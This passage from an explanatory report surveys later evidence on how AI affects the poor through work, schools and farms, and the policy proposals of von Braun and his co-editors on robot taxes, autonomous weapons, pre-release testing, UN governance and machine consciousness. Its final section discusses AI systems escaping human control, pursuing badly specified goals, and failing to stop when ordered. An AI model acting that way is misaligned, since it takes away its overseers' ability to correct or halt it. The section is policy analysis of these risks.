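### Later evidence on work

Economists at the International Monetary Fund soon produced a model of the kind von Braun had asked for. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, imagined a rich and a poor region that differ only in how productively they use their resources. Both produce goods with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", a term that here covers AI as well as machines. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily robots replace workers. It determines how much more heavily the rich region uses robots:

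(robots per worker in the rich region ÷ robots per worker in the poor region) = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

If wages are ten times higher in the rich region, that region has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. Robots save the most money where workers are expensive, so better robots mainly benefit countries that already pay high wages.

Alonso and colleagues then doubled the productivity of robots in both regions. Both gained equally with σ at 1, but with σ at 3, long-run income per person rose by about 39 percent in the rich region and by much less in the poor one. The poor region's output fell during the transition because its savers invested in the rich region's robots instead of at home. Its wages also dropped further and took longer to recover.

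In a version with skilled and unskilled workers and two kinds of goods, the poor region could lose permanently. It specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour, and robots that replace this labour lower the price of those goods.

This supports von Braun's concern about work, but for a different reason. He worried that machines would compete directly with poor workers. In the IMF model, poor countries use few robots, and much of the damage comes from investment going abroad and falling export prices. Stopping capital from leaving would shield the poor region from most of the short-run harm, but its people would also miss the chance to earn income from robots abroad.

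The results depend on the assumptions. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1 percent higher wage was associated with about 1.65 percent more industrial robots per worker, which suggests that σ is above 1, though the estimate is rough. The permanent loss also requires robots to replace mainly unskilled workers. If they replaced skilled workers, the price effect would instead favour poor countries. AI can now do a good deal of office work, so the assumption that mainly unskilled workers are replaced is less safe than it looked in 2020.

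Jeffrey Sachs (2019), in *Some Brief Reflections on Digital Technologies and Economic Development*, accepted that automation was closing the route East Asian countries had taken to wealth, which was exporting clothes and electronics made with cheap labour. He still thought that better health care, education and government would far outweigh the losses for the poorest countries, though he called this an impression. Neither he nor the IMF economists measured what AI had done to jobs in poor countries, so the theory that AI affects poor people through their work is plausible but not directly tested. There is more agreement on policy. Alonso, Kothari and Rehman (2020), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*, urged developing countries to raise productivity and workers' skills, and von Braun and Baumüller had called skills perhaps the most important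 area for action.

### Later evidence on schools

The evidence is stronger for education, where it comes from a randomised trial in Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, reports on the trial, which covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes in each school and grade, chosen at random, used the Gemini tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on tablets or desktop computers, and teachers planned the lessons and led the discussion afterwards.

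Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes than in the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used the tutor.

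Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. If this relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. Google acknowledged that new classroom technology often widens such gaps, and suspected that weak reading, poor computer skills and low motivation held the other pupils back.

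The trial therefore supports both the gain and the harm that von Braun described. It cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the devices and of working in pairs, because the comparison classes continued with ordinary lessons. It also covered only children who were in school and had computers to use, which leaves out many of those he was most concerned about.

### Later evidence on farms

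AI has reached very large numbers of small farmers, mainly through weather forecasts. In 2025 the Indian government sent 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive in their area. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting method. A farmer who plants at the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, so the forecast has to predict the start of lasting rain.

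The researchers first built a statistical model of what farmers could already work out. In one area, historical dates alone gave a 9 percent chance that the rains would start in the week after 26 June, but the chance was 42 percent for a farmer who knew the rains had not yet started. At longer range, AI weather models alone did not reliably beat this simple model, so the researchers combined the two. The combined forecast did better than either and correctly predicted an unusual dry period in early summer 2025.

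Aitken and colleagues argued for judging a forecast's usefulness by whether farmers change their decisions. One season's harvest can be misleading, because a farmer who fears drought may sensibly buy hardier seed that yields less in a good year. An earlier study in about 250 Indian villages supports the view that farmers act on accurate local forecasts, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. But the test works only when the information is sound and farmers understand it, because wrong advice can also change their decisions.

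eTrade for all warns that chatbots can give confident but false answers about pesticides, fertiliser or planting times, which can reduce a farmer's harvest or even endanger health. Poor farmers must also be able to use such services, a condition von Braun had stressed. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes pilot services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that aimed to make access easier by letting farmers ask questions aloud in everyday language. A first user study surveyed more than 800 smallholders, 38 percent of them women, but such a survey cannot show how the advice affected their harvests.

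Evidence on digital advice in general is more encouraging. PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) reports clear positive effects on knowledge, farming practices or productivity in 13 of 15 trials. PxD has an interest in the result because it runs such services and helped deliver the Indian forecasts. Michael Kremer, one of the forecast researchers, sits on its board, as the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) disclosed. Not all of the 15 trials involved AI, and greater knowledge does not necessarily raise a farmer's income. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* reports that such tools raise yields overall, but that early text-message advice in India and training videos in Burkina Faso did little.

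Better tests of AI advice are under way, one of them led by IFPRI, von Braun's former institute. That trial, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), covers 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get the chatbot Farmer.Chat. The researchers will compare farming practices, output and income, and the trial runs until March 2027. A trial in 240 Nigerian villages, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, will measure fertiliser use, yields and profit margins. An Ethiopian trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), continues until January 2028.

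Even good results would show only part of how AI in farming affects poor people. If villages with and without the app sell maize in the same markets, a fall in the price affects both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. Trials of farmers who receive advice also do not show what happens to labourers when larger farms rent machines.

### Paths that remain untested

None of this work tests what AI does for poor people through health care, public services or political voice. On public services, the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot, has resolved more than 8.2 million queries from farmers about welfare payments. That figure is evidence of use, but it does not show whether more eligible people received the money or whether those without phones fell further behind.

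The general shortage of knowledge that von Braun described in 2019 has eased only in some areas. In *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, a white paper mainly about the United States, Lein, Borah and colleagues still described understanding of how AI might reduce or worsen poverty as limited. To supply the missing evidence for health, a trial would have to test, for example, whether a phone can recognise a malnourished child, then follow the children and count how many got food and treatment and recovered.

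## Rules for AI: what he and his co-editors proposed, and where others disagree

Von Braun's most detailed proposals for regulating AI appear in *AI, Robotics, and Humanity*, the introduction to the 2021 volume, which he wrote with Archer, Reichberg and Sánchez Sorondo. The introduction draws partly on the closing statement of the 2019 conference, to which other participants contributed, so its proposals can't be attributed to him alone. Most are only a sentence or two long and leave the details open.

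### Taxing robots and digital capital

The editors argued that governments tax human work through income tax but do not tax robots' work. If companies can also deduct the cost of robots from their taxable profits, the state indirectly subsidises robots. The editors wanted governments to look for such distortions and reverse any that favour robots over workers. They saw robots, AI and other digital capital as a possible tax base, and suggested that the state might redistribute profits from robots' work, for instance to retrain people who lose their jobs. They added that public money had supported many of these inventions.

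In an invented example of the distortion, a warehouse can hire a worker who will accept $30,000 a year after tax. Income tax and social contributions add $10,000, so the worker costs the warehouse $40,000 a year. A robot that does the same work costs $180,000 and lasts five years, which comes to $36,000 a year, ignoring interest and upkeep.

| Yearly cost (illustration) | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|
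| Before tax on labour | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| Tax on labour | $10,000 | none |
| Cost to the firm | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| Cost after deduction from a 25% profit tax | $30,000 | $27,000 |

The firm buys the robot because it is cheaper than employing the worker, even though it costs $6,000 a year more than the worker would take home. Without the tax on labour, the firm would have hired the worker.

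The last row shows a weakness in the editors' reasoning. Firms deduct wages from their taxable profits too, so the deduction cuts both costs by a quarter and does not change which is lower. It favours robots only if firms can claim it faster than the machines wear out. If the warehouse deducts all $180,000 in the first year instead of $36,000 in each of five years, it saves the same $45,000 in tax but gets the money sooner, which is worth about $4,100 at 5 percent interest. The United States has since moved further in this direction with a July 2025 law that made permanent a rule letting firms deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once.

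Many economists oppose a special tax on robots. Governments already tax the profits that robots help to earn, and a robot is hard to define. A tax might cover a welding arm but miss the payroll software that replaces ten clerks. Firms could also move production to a country without the tax. The theoretical objection goes back to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government with a full range of other taxes should not tax the things firms use in production, because such a tax pushes firms towards less efficient methods and shrinks total output. It is better to let firms produce as cheaply as they can, then tax incomes or spending and compensate the people who lose out.

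Real governments do not have a full range of taxes. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) modelled a government that cannot tax each type of worker differently. They found that a robot tax is worthwhile as long as people who can no longer leave routine jobs are still working, and that the best rate is zero once those people retire.

The editors' proposal withstands much of this criticism, because they only asked governments to consider taxing digital capital. A government could also remove the bias by cutting taxes on wages or slowing tax write-offs for machines. The editors acknowledged that nobody had reliable estimates of how many jobs robots destroy or create. They also reported a finding by De Backer and DeStefano, who wrote the volume's chapter on industry, that robots seem to make firms in rich countries less inclined to move production to poorer ones. A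 robot tax in rich countries might therefore protect some jobs in poor countries, though the editors did not make that argument.

Others would spend the gains differently or change the machines. Kai-Fu Lee, another contributor, proposed a "social investment stipend" for people who do care work, community service or education. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, called building machines that imitate human intelligence a design error. He wanted antitrust enforcement and public investment to promote AI that extends what workers can do. A tax can reduce how many robots firms buy, but it does little to make the remaining ones more useful to workers.

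### Autonomous weapons

The editors wrote that no army should deploy unsupervised lethal autonomous weapons, given current and foreseeable technology at the time. They wanted humans to stay accountable so that states could enforce the laws of war and punish violations. They also worried that AI would make it easier to start wars and would encourage pre-emptive strikes. In their view, fear of falling behind a rival did not excuse skipping safety research, testing or training.

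In the volume's chapter on military robots, Swett, Hahn and Llorens explain why armies still want autonomy. Machines can decide faster and handle more information than people, and they can keep working when the enemy disrupts communications. Such disruption is the hardest case for the editors' rule, because a drone whose link is jammed must either break off its attack or choose a target by itself. An army that follows the rule has to break off, and may lose to an army that ignores it.

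Reichberg and his co-author Henrik Syse also set out a moral argument for such weapons in their chapter. As the four editors summarise it, robots would act only on rational assessment, while emotions often lead soldiers to judge badly. Reichberg and Syse replied that emotions also help people to judge well, that being killed by a machine violates human dignity in a way that being killed by a person does not, and that military honour depends on both sides running similar risks, which they no longer do if one side sends robots.

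The argument for the weapons is weaker than it looks, because a robot that feels no anger still has to recognise that a soldier is surrendering. The reply about equal risk would also rule out remotely piloted drones, which armies already use widely. The reply about dignity would apply however accurate the machines became, but the editors tied their own rule to the state of technology, so better machines could make that rule obsolete.

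Recent popes have taken a firmer line. Human Rights Watch (2026) quotes Francis's 2024 warning that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human ...". It also quotes Leo XIV, who wrote in his encyclical that states cannot delegate the decision to use lethal force to opaque or automated processes.

The editors did not define supervision. It could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that someone watches a screen and can call off an attack. A person with a few seconds to decide may be legally responsible without being able to judge whether the machine is right.

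Nobumasa Akiyama writes in his chapter that AI might help leaders think clearly in a nuclear crisis and so prevent an accidental launch. But he also warns that a leader who relied too heavily on its advice could make a disastrous mistake, even if no machine had the power to launch. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and others insisted in a declaration that an automated system should never make the final decision to fire a nuclear weapon (Aleteia, 2026). It is unclear whether von Braun signed it.

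The editors called international standards urgent, but governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

### Tests before release

Von Braun and his co-editors wanted developers to put new AI software through ethical and safety tests, such as checks for social impact or hidden racial prejudice, and to release it only if it passed. This went further than the Academy's 2016 workshop, which had suggested that such tests might be needed. The editors repeated the workshop's call for outside civil boards. They also wanted independent design teams to double-check safety, and companies to set up their own ethics and safety boards. They wrote that developers have a responsibility to build "trustworthy and controllable" robots, and that this responsibility should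 ideally become a legal duty.

They reasoned that AI can have biases and harmful effects its makers do not expect, and they wanted regulators to deal with these before anyone suffers. One pressing problem they cited was software that infers people's feelings from their faces.

In her chapter on regulation, Kane wrote that AI is hard to regulate because it is too complex for most non-specialists to understand and because an application is often obsolete by the time the rules for it are ready. She distinguished between rules for one sector, such as finance or health care, and rules for AI in general. The editors' test applies to AI in general, but a program that reads X-rays and one that advises farmers can fail in very different ways, so a single test is unlikely to suit both. A large company can pay for repeated testing, but a small firm that makes a cheap tool for rural clinics may give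 up, and the clinics' poor patients would lose a service that von Braun wanted them to have. The editors acknowledged that AI systems are hard to test, but they did not explain who would set the pass mark.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires similar checks for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must assess these systems before selling them and examine the training data for bias. Most developers may do the assessment themselves, so the Act provides less independent scrutiny than the civil boards the editors had in mind.

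### A global framework under the United Nations

National strategies, especially those of the United States and China, dominated AI when the editors wrote. The editors asked whether countries could instead agree on common standards and openness while protecting intellectual property and fair competition. They expected this to take many rounds of negotiation, as the rules on trade and foreign investment did, and thought the United Nations could provide the framework. They also thought the European Union would have a strong interest in taking part and that civil society groups could help protect privacy.

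Trade is an encouraging comparison in one way, because rival countries have managed to agree on detailed rules. But the round of talks that created the World Trade Organization took more than seven years, and AI changes a great deal within months. A country that lowers its tariffs also usually gets access to foreign markets in return, while a country with the best AI may see little to gain from sharing it or accepting limits. Breaches of AI rules would be harder to detect too, because tariffs are public but a company can train a model in secret.

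The UN has since taken the more modest step of creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence on the technology's risks and effects. The Holy See (2026) welcomed this mission in New York on 19 June, at the first interactive dialogue with the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. Like the scientific panel on food that divided experts in 2021, the AI panel can inform governments but not bind them.

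Leo XIV pointed to the same gap when he met AI researchers in October 2026. Catholic Culture reports that he told them many of the right ethical principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, particularly international ones, that can apply them. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Leo from a group of experts and technology leaders, goes further than the 2021 editors did by proposing a binding treaty with an independent oversight body that has enforcement powers.

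### Could a machine be conscious, or a person?

On this subject the volume's contributors disagreed openly, and the editors chose to bring the different positions together without deciding between them.

Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider distinguished two kinds of computation in the brain that people usually call consciousness. In one, the brain selects a piece of information and makes it available to all its other processes. In the other, it monitors its own work, which gives a person a sense of being right or wrong. They thought that current AI mostly resembled the brain's unconscious processing, but that a machine with both abilities would behave as if it were conscious. They accepted that defining consciousness this way would not satisfy everyone.

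The neuroscientist Wolf Singer thought it was too early to debate whether machines could be conscious or morally responsible. He argued that brains and machines solve similar tasks in different ways. He also traced morality, responsibility and some aspects of subjective experience to human culture. On this view, studying single brains cannot fully explain these, so copying how one brain works might not reproduce them.

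The philosopher Markus Gabriel argued that a robot could not be conscious. He defines consciousness as a feature of the whole relationship between an animal and its environment, and a robot is not an animal. His conclusion follows from this definition, so it will not persuade anyone who accepts Dehaene's definition instead.

Sánchez Sorondo was concerned with personhood and freedom. Drawing on Aristotle and Christian theology, he held that a free being acts for its own sake and must have a spiritual soul. He regarded a robot as an instrument that people make for their own purposes. It may do its task better than any human, but it cannot choose a different purpose from the one its makers programmed.

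Archer disagreed with her fellow editor. She pointed out that transplants and implants have already made many human bodies partly artificial, so being organic cannot be what makes someone a person. Robots can now detect errors, extend their own programming and adapt to their surroundings. She asked whether they might be persons too, and argued that humans and robots could work together and even become friends.

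The editors suggested that different definitions of consciousness explain much of the dispute. That explains the disagreement between Dehaene and Gabriel well, but Archer and Sánchez Sorondo also disagree about what gives a being its standing. Most contributors agreed with Sánchez Sorondo that robots are not persons and should not have rights. Von Braun and Baumüller complained only that robot rights received too much attention compared with poverty.

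A government can refuse legal personhood to machines without settling any of this. In October 2026 Leo XIV gave a practical reason to refuse. If the law treats an AI system as a person, people harmed by the system may confront "a faceless entity" instead of the humans responsible.

### AI escaping human control

Some AI researchers fear that people could lose control of very capable systems, with catastrophic results. The editors addressed this only briefly in their 2021 introduction, where they cited "long-term scenarios" that may ultimately challenge the place of humans in society as a reason to pay attention to ethics. They did not describe the scenarios, estimate how likely they are or propose a response.

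They cited Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about how to control AI, but only on personhood and on how machines learn from examples. They also cited Richard Danzig's work on militaries losing control of new technology in a passage about more destructive weapons. Archer was sceptical of the popular fear that robots will take over, and traced much of it to science fiction.

A system can cause great harm while pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it, if they specified that goal badly. This danger remains even if Sánchez Sorondo is right that a robot cannot choose its own purpose. The signatories of the Academy's 2016 statement had recognized this risk when they asked for special care with value functions.

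It is unclear whether von Braun has since taken a position on loss of control. In March 2025 he spoke about harm to children, stalled legislation and the duties of people who write algorithms, according to Catholic News Service and Giribaldi, but neither account includes a remark on loss of control. The unsigned concept note for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' 2024 plenary listed regulatory options for the risks of AI as a topic for discussion, but it does not mention loss of control.

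Others at the Vatican have been more explicit. On 28 September 2026, Leo XIV told journalists on his plane that experts' concerns about AI deserve to be taken seriously and are not "fake news". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) called this an apparent rebuke of President Trump. A month later, Russell told the Pontifical Academy for Life's meeting that leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines while admitting that success might kill everyone. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports that he called for systems guaranteed to remain under control.

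Von Braun and his co-editors proposed a legal duty to build controllable systems. This could help here, but they did not explain how a regulator would check compliance. Their examples of tests concern social impact and prejudice, not whether a system stops when ordered to. Tests before release would also come too late if a system escaped control while its developer was still using it internally.
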